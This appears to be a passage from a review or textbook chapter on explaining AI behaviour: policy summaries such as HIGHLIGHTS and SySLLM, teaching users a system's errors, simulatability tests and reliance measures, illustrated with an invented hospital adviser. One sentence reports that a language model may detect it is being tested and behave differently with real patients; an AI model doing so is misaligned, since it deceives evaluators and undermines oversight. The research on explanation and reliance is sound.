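A doctor who uses an AI adviser needs some idea of how it will handle future patients. She could watch it decide other cases, but she would not have time to watch thousands. Designers therefore make a policy summary, a small selection or description of the system's behaviour meant to convey its whole policy.

### How a few chosen cases can convey a rule

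A random sample consists mostly of routine cases. Suppose only one patient in 50 at the invented hospital has both low blood pressure and raised lactate. About two-thirds of random samples of 20 patients would include no such patient, and a doctor shown one of those samples would see no sign of half the admission rule.

Six well-chosen patients can convey the whole rule:

| Facts present | Recommends admission? |
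|---|---|
| Low blood pressure, raised lactate | Yes |
| Age 65 or over, heart disease | Yes |
| Low blood pressure, age 65 or over | No |
| Low blood pressure, heart disease | No |
| Raised lactate, age 65 or over | No |
| Raised lactate, heart disease | No |

If the doctor assumes that an extra risk factor never counts against admission, she can work out what the adviser would decide for the other ten possible patients. Anyone with three or four of the risk factors has one of the first two pairs, so the adviser would admit them. Anyone with one or none has fewer risk factors than a patient it would not admit, so it would not admit them either.

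The same six cases would mislead a doctor who expected the adviser to treat each new patient like the most similar patients among them. The patient with all four facts differs from each of the six by two facts, so all six are equally similar to her. The adviser would admit only two of the six, so the doctor would expect it to send the new patient home, but it would admit her.

The best selection therefore depends on how the viewer generalises. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) considers two kinds of learner. One imitates, predicting that the agent will do what it did in similar situations. The other infers which rewards would explain the agent's actions, then uses them to predict what it will do in other situations. An imitator needs examples of many kinds of patient. Someone inferring rewards may learn more from a few cases in which goals conflict,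 such as a moderately ill patient who arrives when only one bed is left.

### The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm

A standard way to choose cases comes from Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*. It favours states in which the choice of action matters most, according to the agent's own Q-values. The importance of a state *s* is the gap between its best and worst actions:

*I*(*s*) = max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*), over all actions *a*

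Suppose the hospital's learning agent gives these values to the options for two patients:

| Patient | Admission | Discharge | Observation | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| Second | 5 | −10 | 1 | 15 |

The agent would admit both patients. Any option would be acceptable for the first, but discharging the second would be disastrous, so a summary with room for only one case would show the second.

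The algorithm builds the summary while the agent runs:

1. Let the agent act in a simulation, and calculate the importance of each state it reaches.
2. If the summary has room, add the state. If it is full, add the state only if it is more important than the least important one there, and drop that one.
3. Save the states just before and after as a short clip, since a single moment is hard to interpret.
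4. Skip the next stretch of the simulation, so that clips do not overlap.

The most important states may all be alike, and five clips of nearly identical emergencies would waste the doctor's time. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces that one only if the new state is more important. A less important state can therefore stay in the summary because it differs from the more important ones.

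Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS on three Pacman-playing agents, trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games respectively. Forty people watched five-clip summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, earning 10 cents whenever they picked the better one. The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. The opening clips were especially misleading about the best agent, perhaps because it took more risks early in the game.

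In a second experiment, with 48 people, the more varied summaries helped with the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents. Participants often mentioned a clip in which a ghost caught the weakest agent. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the first experiment, people compared the 400-game and 2,000-game agents more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS summaries than with random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers don't know what a short summary has left out.

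The formula has two weaknesses, both of which Amir and Amir acknowledge. It depends on the worst action, even if the agent would never choose it, so every case would look important if the hospital added a terrible option for every patient. The formula also relies on the agent's estimates of how good each action is. Suppose the agent had learned from hospital records that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, as the model in the 1990s did. It might then rate admission and discharge about equally for patients with asthma. HIGHLIGHTS would leave those patients out, although they are the ones the doctor most needs to see.

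### Choosing cases for a particular decision

*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) uses a similar idea, that a robot's choice matters a great deal in a few "critical states" and very little in most others, to help people decide when to trust the robot. In its user studies, people who saw how the robot acted in the states it rated critical developed more appropriate trust than people who watched it over time. Because the robot picks the states, this method can miss the same dangers as HIGHLIGHTS.

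A manager choosing between two systems needs to see different cases. Amitai and Amir (2022) point out in *I Don't Think So* that separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries can make two agents look alike even if one is much better, because both may act the same way in the states ranked as most important. Their method instead shows states where the agents would choose different actions. In their user studies, people performed better with these summaries than with HIGHLIGHTS.

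Suppose a rival company offers the hospital an adviser that recommends admission for anyone with at least two of the four facts. The rival adviser agrees with the current one about 12 of the 16 possible patients. The manager needs to see only the other four, who have one fact from each pair and whom only the rival would admit. These cases show her how the two advisers differ, but she still needs medical evidence to judge which recommendation is better. She also can't use them to find mistakes that both advisers make.

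Other users want to know when to take over. In *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) studied this with a simulated car that drove well in three lanes of a motorway but badly in the leftmost one, where it only accelerated or only braked. They scored each candidate summary by training a simple model on its clips and measuring how well that model predicted the agent's actions in other situations. There were too many possible summaries to test them all, so they searched with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines parts of the best candidates.

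The 160 participants saw a summary of five clips, then chose from pairs of paused scenes the one scene in each pair where they would take the wheel. People who saw a high-scoring summary chose better than those who saw a low-scoring one (*p* = 0.02). This is evidence that the score measures something useful, but the experiment did not compare the summaries with HIGHLIGHTS or random clips, and only five questions per person counted.

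Designers can also arrange cases as a course. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes earlier work in which demonstrations of a robot's policy gradually got harder, so that learners did not have to take in the whole policy at once. Learners took regular tests, and those who answered incorrectly could get more demonstrations and another test. A course on the hospital's adviser might begin with patients who have only one complete pair of facts, and move on to the mixed pairs once the doctor can predict the adviser's advice for the first group.

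### Written summaries of behaviour

Viewers of clips have to work out the pattern in the agent's behaviour themselves. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) presents SySLLM, which uses a language model to describe the pattern in words. A program runs the agent and translates everything the agent observes and does into short sentences, such as that there is a locked door ahead and that the agent moves forward. GPT-4-turbo then summarises this record. If the record is too long, the model summarises it in parts and then summarises the summaries. It writes several versions, and the software picks one whose meaning is fairly typical of them.

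One of the agents had to find a key and unlock a door, but could see only a few squares around itself. According to SySLLM's summary, the agent moved forward until it met an obstacle, kept to the wall on its right, and reacted only to nearby objects. A viewer might need many clips to notice this behavior.

To check SySLLM's summaries, Admoni and colleagues asked graduate students who had trained such agents to watch two-minute videos and write their own summaries. With partial matches counted as half, SySLLM's summaries covered 84% of the students' points, and the students accepted 84% of the points in SySLLM's summaries. All the students rejected one claim, that an agent frequently checked for walls. But the students knew only what they had seen in the videos, so their agreement does not prove that a summary describes the policy correctly.

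The researchers then compared SySLLM with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos in a study of 192 people, 75.5% of whom said the written summary better conveyed an agent's behaviour. In a second task, participants received one kind of summary and tried to pick the matching agent from three short videos. Those who read summaries did not do significantly better for any of the three agents, though they were more confident about the short-sighted one than those who watched videos. The preference for text is therefore not evidence that it would help doctors recognise the adviser's behaviour.

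### Teams of agents and questions from users

A hospital might use several agents at once, with one ordering tests, another assigning beds and a third sending porters. Summarizing each agent separately would not show how they work together. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026, first released November 2025) address this in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*. Their method draws a diagram of each run, with a node for each task and the agents that completed it. An arrow from one task to another means the first came before the second. If no path connects two tasks, their order is unknown.

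In a study with 20 participants, people answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with these summaries and 3.1 with a separate graph for each agent. The questions were about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and which tasks had to come first. Participants rated the new summaries higher for completeness, but not significantly higher for understanding or satisfaction.

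A diagram describes only one run, so the interface showed the three most common plans from 100 runs. This works if the team tends to repeat the same plans. In the largest search-and-rescue simulation, with nine robots and seven tasks, all 100 runs produced different diagrams, so three of them would have shown little about the other 97.

Boggess and colleagues also let users ask when agents do a task, why they don't do it under certain conditions, and what they do next. To answer a "when" question, the software looks for the shortest set of conditions that separates the moments when the agents did the task from those when they did not. In the hospital, the answer might be that the blood test must be complete before the agents assign a bed, and that a porter may also need to be free. The software uses "may" when the runs do not show which event came first. In a second study, 21 people predicted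 the agents' behaviour significantly better with these answers than with answers that combined a separate explanation for each agent.

The conditions come from a limited number of runs, so they are not guaranteed to hold in new cases, unlike the sufficient reasons described earlier. They can also be too vague to use. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the answers to "when" questions contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones.

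With a single AI adviser, a doctor can enter an imaginary patient and see what it recommends. This lets her investigate whatever worries her, but she will not find a fault in a situation she never thinks to try. Cases selected automatically could include such a situation.

### Practising on the system's mistakes

Onboarding trains people before they start working with an AI system, sometimes with practice on cases that the system tends to get wrong. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues automated most of this process. Their software grouped similar past cases in which people and the AI performed differently, and a language model described each group. People then studied the descriptions and practised. The training made them more accurate at classifying images with an AI's help, but it did not improve their accuracy when they used GPT-3.5-turbo to answer questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice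 test.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why. They began by asking whether there was anything to teach. A pattern is worth teaching if it covers many of the system's errors and if the system often fails where the pattern applies:

coverage = errors in the group ÷ all errors

error ratio = errors in the group ÷ correct answers in the group

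Suppose the hospital's adviser was wrong about 100 of its last 1,000 patients. For 80 of these patients, the blood sample had stood too long, and the adviser was wrong about 40 of them. This pattern has a coverage of 40% and an error ratio of 1, so a lesson about old samples would be well worth the doctors' time.

Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill they required, and looked for skills with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning at least one wrong answer in three. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, while the stronger GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. A lesson about these patterns would therefore have covered a much smaller share of GPT-4o's mistakes.

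Finding the patterns automatically was harder. The researchers had another language model, o3-mini, rate from 1 to 5 how closely each method's descriptions matched the known patterns. The 2023 method never averaged more than 3.25, a level at which descriptions often omit something essential. Giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common usually did better.

They then repeated the MMLU study, this time asking people before and after the training whether they would use the AI for each question. The earlier study had counted how many questions people answered correctly with the AI's help. Of the 20 participants, 18 became better at anticipating the AI's failures, and the average improvement was large. People who know that an AI is likely to be wrong may still have no better answer of their own, which could explain why the earlier study found no benefit. However, the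 participants were doctoral students and their friends, everyone saw the same questions twice, and there was no untrained group for comparison.

The training also made people worse on some subjects:

| Subject | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
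| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

On the subjects where people got worse, they seem to have applied descriptions that did not clearly fit. A doctor who has learned to distrust the adviser when a blood sample has stood too long could similarly reject its advice about the patient with all four facts, even though that patient's age and heart disease are enough for admission. Good practice cases would include some in which the warning sign is present and the advice is still right.

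What users have learned about a system's errors also goes out of date when the developer changes the system. Users then need to see what has changed, for example through the side-by-side demonstrations that *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) tests.

### How selected cases can mislead

A summary that shows only critical cases gives little information about how the adviser handles routine ones. Suppose that 100 of the hospital's next 10,000 patients are critical cases, and that the adviser gives wrong advice on 20 of those and 99 of the rest. Someone who saw only the critical cases would think it was wrong 20% of the time, when its overall error rate is 1.2%, and might then override good advice about routine patients. If the adviser were instead excellent on critical cases and unreliable on routine ones, the same person would trust bad advice about routine patients.

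Dramatic events in a summary can also lead people to overlook the agent's other behavior. In a pilot study, Menkes and colleagues asked people to identify the driving agent they had seen in a summary. If the summary contained a collision, participants tended to pick an agent that crashed, regardless of its speed or how it changed lanes.

Designers could label each case with how often such cases occur and show a typical case beside the extreme ones. In *Reinforcement Learning Explained via Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières, Cooper and Bannay propose showing the best, worst and most probable scenarios that could follow from a given state. Finding these exactly is computationally hard, so they approximate the worst case by training a second agent to control the environment and work against the agent being explained. For the best case, the second agent is trained to help it.

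Viewers may also attribute goals to the system that it does not have, because people explain actions by beliefs and desires, and several policies can produce the same few clips. Suppose the hospital's adviser had learned to admit everyone who arrived at night, and the night patients in the summary happened to be frail. The doctor would probably conclude that the adviser was being careful with frail people. A clip in which it did not admit a similar patient at noon would correct her, but the designer would have to suspect the fault to know that this clip was needed.

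A written summary can make this problem worse by stating the goal outright. One participant in the SySLLM study had noticed an agent turning corners for no apparent reason, and said that the summary "explains why". Another, quoted in the 2025 version of *From Actions to Words*, believed that the text had revealed "strategies and code" the agent was using. GPT-4-turbo was given a description of the task and a record of the agent's observations, actions and rewards, but no information about its internal workings, so its account of the agent's reasons was a guess based on behaviour, like the viewer's own.

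Finally, the cases may be unrealistic. A simulator that generated each medical fact separately would produce combinations that rarely occur in real patients, and it might never produce a missing test result or a record that belongs to someone else. The hospital can avoid some of these problems by running the adviser on last month's patient records, which is enough to show what it would have recommended. But if an agent makes a series of decisions, its first choice changes what happens next, and the old records don't show how the patient would have responded to a different choice. A language model may also detect that it is being tested, as Claude sometimes did, and behave differently with a real patient.

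## Testing whether an explanation lets people predict the system

Several of the experiments on policy summaries asked people to predict what an agent would do. Researchers can use the same task to test almost any explanation, from a list of rules to a reasoning trace. It measures simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict the system's output on new cases. Unlike hint tests, it does not require planting a cue that sways the model.

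### Measuring the gain from an explanation

In the most common version, an observer sees a case and the system's answer to it, then predicts how the system will answer a changed version of the case. The observer predicts once without the explanation and once with it. The gain is the difference in accuracy:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The method goes back to Hase and Bansal (2020) and Chen and colleagues (2023). *Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes a related task in which people change a fact themselves to get a different answer from the system.

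How accurately people predict a system after reading an explanation means little unless we know how accurately they would predict it without one. Suppose doctors who have read an explanation correctly predict the system's recommendation for 80 patients in 100. If they could have predicted 78 correctly from their medical knowledge alone, the explanation barely improved their predictions.

A high baseline also leaves little room for improvement. Observers who start at 90% cannot gain more than ten points, however good the explanation is. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

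normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A score of 1 means observers with the explanation predicted every answer correctly, 0 means the explanation made no difference, and a negative score means it misled them. For example, explanations by the language model Qwen 3 32B raised observers' accuracy from 71.18% to 81.44%. That is 10.26 of a possible 28.82 percentage points, a normalised gain of 35.6%. The measure becomes unstable when the baseline is close to 100%, because a few lucky guesses can change it a lot.

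### How a true reason can mislead

Suppose the hospital's adviser recommends admission for the patient with all four facts, and the doctor reads only "low blood pressure and raised lactate". Those two facts are sufficient for admission under the adviser's rule. The next patient is 70 and has heart disease, but her blood pressure and lactate are normal. The doctor may well assume that the two facts are also necessary and predict that the adviser will send her home, but the rule admits her. The explanation guaranteed admission for patients with both facts and contained no information about anyone else.

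We can work out how this doctor would score. Suppose that without an explanation she expects the adviser to repeat its first answer, and that with one she treats whatever she reads as the whole rule:

| Changed cases | Correct with no explanation | Correct with one reason | Correct with both reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 4 patients with one fact removed | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| The 6 patients with two facts removed | 2 | 5 | 6 |
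| All 15 other possible patients | 6 | 12 | 15 |

The single reason doubles her accuracy over all 15 patients, a normalised gain of 67%, but halves it over the four most similar patients. The doctor, the rule and the explanation are the same each time, so a researcher could get either result by choosing different test cases. The overall average also does not show that all three of her mistakes are about patients aged 65 or over with heart disease.

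### Language models as observers

Most recent studies use language models as observers because they are cheaper than people. In February 2026, Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on two-way choices from seven datasets. The models judged, for instance, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to resign, and explained their answers. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases. For most of the datasets, the second case in a pair was a real record that differed from the first in one or two features. Five language models made the predictions.

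Every model's explanations improved the observers' predictions, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11.0% to 36.5% after normalisation. Part of the benefit came from correcting the observers' tendency to predict too often that the answer would change. When the answer stayed the same, the observer Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% with it.

The average normalised gain was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. For each model examined, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction.

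Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family, such as Claude instead of GPT-5, that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation improved predictions more in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. But explanations from models that had played no part in the decision still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. The remaining advantage may not require self-knowledge. A model that has learned to associate short service with resignation may mention short service in its explanations and use it in its decisions without examining its own reasoning.

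In June, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared models' own explanations with feature attributions, another name for feature-importance scores. Three models with seven or eight billion parameters answered questions about short passages. The changed case was another question about the same passage, and GPT-5-mini predicted the answer. The table gives the range of gains across the three models, in percentage points of exactly correct predictions over 1,204 pairs of questions:

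| Explanation | Gain |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| That sentence and its most influential words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Rewording the attributions made them more fluent but much less useful than quoting the sentence. The large gain from step-by-step reasoning needs more caution, because much of it seems to come from information about the passage. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2. In one example, the follow-up question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning already stated that the passage did not mention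 such an office. The observer could take the answer from the reasoning without learning how the model makes decisions.

This may be why the February study had the opposite result for the Qwen 3 models, whose short explanations to users were more helpful than their reasoning traces. Those traces were over five times as long and concerned a single patient or employee, so they were less likely to contain the answer to the next question.

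### People as observers

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) tested people as well as language models. The task used yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge. The researchers changed the questions in seven ways, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 wrote the explanations, both as step-by-step reasoning and as justifications after the answer.

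The explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker language model by about 30 points and that of a stronger one by about 15. The 28 human volunteers, who saw only GPT-4's explanations, improved from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, although some of that increase may have come from seeing the same question twice.

The volunteers' comments suggest why they gained so little. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, but were less useful when that question changed a condition they had not covered, as with the doctor who reads only one reason. Some explanations also led people to abandon a correct first guess. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

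In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit examples and watch how a model's predictions and explanations changed. They still predicted its output on new examples only slightly better than chance, and explanations did not improve their accuracy, even for simple linear models.

People can fail to predict a system even when its explanations are correct. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, invented an AI that sorted graphs into two classes, so they knew exactly which part of each graph determined its answer. They showed 200 people highlights of that part that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% accurate. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, people predicted the AI's answers less well at 70% and 55% than at 100%. But even with perfect highlighting, only some did much better than chance. Some who predicted well described the wrong pattern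 when asked what the AI was using, so a correct prediction does not prove that someone understands the rule.

### Explaining unusual behaviour

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues studied odd behaviour in ordinary use. They started with tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. One AI system flagged surprising responses, and an AI agent then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

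The researchers turned these experiments into prediction questions with known answers. An observer read the conversation and predicted whether a particular edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. An edit counted as having an effect if it changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it changed the rate by 15 or less. The edits without an effect were hard to rule out, because the agent had selected them as promising enough to test.

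Observers first used three tools for reading a model's internal activity, including the natural language autoencoders described earlier. None improved on reading the conversation alone. The autoencoder's descriptions often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that worked.

In a separate experiment, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B explained their own behaviour, and five observers, language models of varying ability, used the explanations to predict it. The explanations did not improve the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues then trained both Qwen models on tens of thousands of the agent's findings. The trained models' explanations helped weak observers but made strong ones less accurate, because they confidently made specific claims about what would change the behaviour, and these were often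 wrong.

This study also found no sign that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. When Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of the same size were trained on the same data about one of them, the model predicting itself did no better than the other.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Changed cases | Observers | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and Roth, January | Altered general-knowledge questions | Two language models and 28 people | About 30 and 15 points for the models, 2 for people |
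| Mayne and colleagues, February | Mostly similar records from the same dataset | Five language models | 4 to 11 points, depending on the model explained |
| Hong and Roth, June | Other questions about the same passage | GPT-5-mini | −1 to 24 points, depending on the explanation |
| Karvonen and colleagues, August | Edited prompts | Five language models | None before training; after it, better for weak observers and worse for strong ones |

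How researchers changed the cases probably explains much of the difference between the February and August results. A patient record has a short, fixed list of features, so an explanation that names the important ones will cover many of the possible changes. A conversation can change in many more ways, and its explanation may not mention the one that matters. The August study also deliberately selected surprising behaviour.

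The February study has some evidence for this. When Mayne and colleagues replaced the records with written questions about social stereotypes, normalised gain fell from 35.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and from 34.9% to 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. The change of subject may account for part of the drop, since explanations were also poor for the moral dilemmas. In another test, normalised gain shrank as the two records became less alike.

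How much an explanation helps also depends on the observer. In February, Qwen3-32B improved by 11.9 points as an observer, from a baseline of 65.0%, while the stronger Gemini 3 Flash improved by 4.8 points from 79.4%. Qwen3-32B also gained more as a share of the possible improvement, about 34% compared with 23%, though the gap is smaller on this measure. A strong observer can work out much of an explanation's content without being told. If it already predicts well from the conversation, as the best observers did in August, a confident but wrong explanation is more likely to harm its predictions.

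The January volunteers don't fit this pattern. They could have improved on their baseline by 38.6 points, and they gained about 5% of that. Scoring may explain some of the contrast with the language models. The models could decline to guess for lack of information, so an explanation may have made them guess more often as well as more accurately. None of the four studies varied the cases, the observers and the baseline separately, so they don't show how much each contributes.

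### Whether a language model can stand in for a person

In January, the language model's predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some researchers still use models as substitutes for people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one model to predict another and uses the first model's accuracy to estimate how useful explanations would be to people, on the grounds that simulatability correlates with people's own assessments of usefulness.

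*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a substitute can score well while making little use of the explanation. The observers in the study predicted the output of systems that classify text, for example by a person's profession. The system had got half the test cases wrong, so an observer that always gave the correct category would score 50%. Yet with only the task description and the category names, observers scored above 70% on several datasets. They apparently tended to make the same mistakes as the system, and explanations usually did little to improve their scores.

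Hiding the category names is one remedy, but it creates another shortcut. Poché and colleagues tested an "explanation" that only revealed what each hidden label meant, such as "surgeon", and it beat every real method. Instructions may not solve the problem either. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) tells its observer to predict the AI's behaviour and not to answer the question itself, but when Poché and colleagues told observers to simulate the system, the observers' scores generally fell. Among other things, Poché and colleagues recommend using more cases that the system gets wrong and checking how well an explanation scores if it only reveals what the labels mean.

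A language model is still useful for discarding explanations that contain no usable information. But a good score from a model does not show that a doctor would notice the same information, remember it and apply it to the next patient.

### Predicting a system and knowing whether it is right

A gain in prediction is evidence that an explanation contains information about the system's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the explanation is faithful, since explanations from other models produced most of the gain in February. It also doesn't show that the system is right. If a doctor knew that the system recommended admitting every patient who arrived at night, she could predict those recommendations, but she would still need medical knowledge to see that they were bad.

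In the February results, for example, observers with explanations predicted about 79% of the models' answers, but only about 58% of those answers were correct. When the models' stated confidence was low, accuracy was higher, at 67.8%, but observers predicted only 63.9% of the answers.

Knowing how a system works could help people catch its errors, but this has to be tested separately from whether they can predict its output. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) warns against relying on substitute tasks to evaluate explanations. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) measured both prediction and error-catching in experiments with 3,800 people. Participants who could see the workings of a model with only a few inputs were better at predicting its output, but no better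 at following it when doing so would have helped them. Seeing a model's workings also made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because there was too much information to take in.

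## When explanations help people follow good advice and reject bad advice

A doctor who can predict what the hospital's adviser will recommend still has to decide whether to follow the advice. To test whether an explanation improves that decision, researchers give people advice that is sometimes wrong, with or without the explanation, and compare their decisions.

### Splitting accuracy into two parts

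Let *p* be the proportion of cases in which the AI adviser is right. Let *a* be agreement, the proportion of its right recommendations that people follow. Let *r* be error recovery, the proportion of its wrong recommendations that people replace with the correct answer. If each case has one correct answer, then:

accuracy = *p* · *a* + (1 − *p*) · *r*

This holds because people can reach a correct decision only by following right advice or by overriding wrong advice with the right answer. For the two doctors compared in the first section, the shares of correct decisions are 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 and 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.7.

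The formula also shows how an explanation can raise accuracy without helping anyone tell right advice from wrong. Suppose there are only two options, and the explanation makes people more likely to follow every recommendation by the same amount, *d*. Agreement rises by *d* and recovery falls by *d*, so accuracy changes by:

*pd* − (1 − *p*)*d* = (2*p* − 1)*d*

An explanation improves people's judgement of advice only if it increases their use of right advice more than their use of wrong advice. Accuracy can also rise just because people follow the advice more often. If the adviser is right 80% of the time, people who follow it 10 percentage points more often gain 6 points of accuracy, and a more confident tone could produce the same gain. If the adviser is right half the time, they gain nothing, and if it is right 30% of the time, they lose 4 points.

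Recovery rates from different tasks are hard to compare because they depend on the number of options. With two options, anyone who rejects the wrong one gets the right one, but with eight, someone who rejects the adviser's wrong answer and guesses has a one in seven chance of being right.

Agreement has another weakness, which is that it includes cases where people would have made the same decision without any advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies, ten of which used measures that take people's first decisions into account. Suppose a doctor decides about 100 patients, sees the adviser's recommendations, and then decides again:

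| Adviser | Doctor's first decision | Patients | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | 12 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 |

Her agreement is 72 out of 80, or 90%. But she needed the advice for only 20 of those patients, and she switched to the right decision for 12 of them, so her "relative AI reliance" is 60%. Her error recovery is 9 out of 20, or 45%. Among the 12 patients she had judged correctly before seeing wrong advice, she kept her decision for 9, so her "relative self-reliance" is 75%.

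### Visual puzzles and logic questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which science and engineering students earned money for each correct answer. The first two used RAVEN puzzles, which resemble a well-known intelligence test. Each puzzle shows a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and the solver picks that panel from eight options.

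In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw an explanation. They could change their answer at each step. The explanation was either a few lines written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affected the output of DCNet, a neural network trained on these puzzles.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
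| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made students more accurate. The explanation made them significantly more confident but no more accurate. Cohen and colleagues also looked at the 206 cases in which a student's first answer differed from the AI's. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, accuracy fell slightly, from 64.8% to 62.0%, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

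The second experiment had 100 students in five groups of 20, and each student solved ten difficult puzzles. Students working alone got 24.6% right. The other four groups saw an AI's answer, either alone or with a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each option. These groups got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, and the differences between them were not significant.

The AI answered six of the ten puzzles correctly. Students with written explanations followed 84.2% of its right answers but recovered from only 16.2% of its wrong ones. Students with probabilities followed 75.8% and recovered from 37.5%. Across the four formats, the differences in recovery fell just short of significance (*p* = .055), meaning that differences this large would appear about one time in 18 if the format had no effect. The group with written explanations also got its answers from Claude, while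 the group with probabilities got them from DCNet, and the researchers picked puzzles for each group so that the AI would get six right. The wrong answers in one group may therefore have been easier to spot.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the decisions would have been if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever the most likely option led the next by more than 10 percentage points, and otherwise kept the student's answer. Accuracy in the probability group would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%. The whole gain would have come from accepting more right answers, since recovery would have fallen to 31.2%.

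The third experiment used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, and again six out of ten were right. There were 80 students in four groups of 20:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Recovery from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
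| Explanation by human experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

In every row, overall accuracy is the average of students' accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong, weighted by how often each occurred. For ChatGPT-5's explanations, this is 0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475 = 0.725. These explanations raised accuracy by 24 percentage points compared with showing the answer alone, 16 because students followed more right answers and 8 because they corrected more wrong ones. The explanations therefore helped students tell right answers from wrong, but students still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

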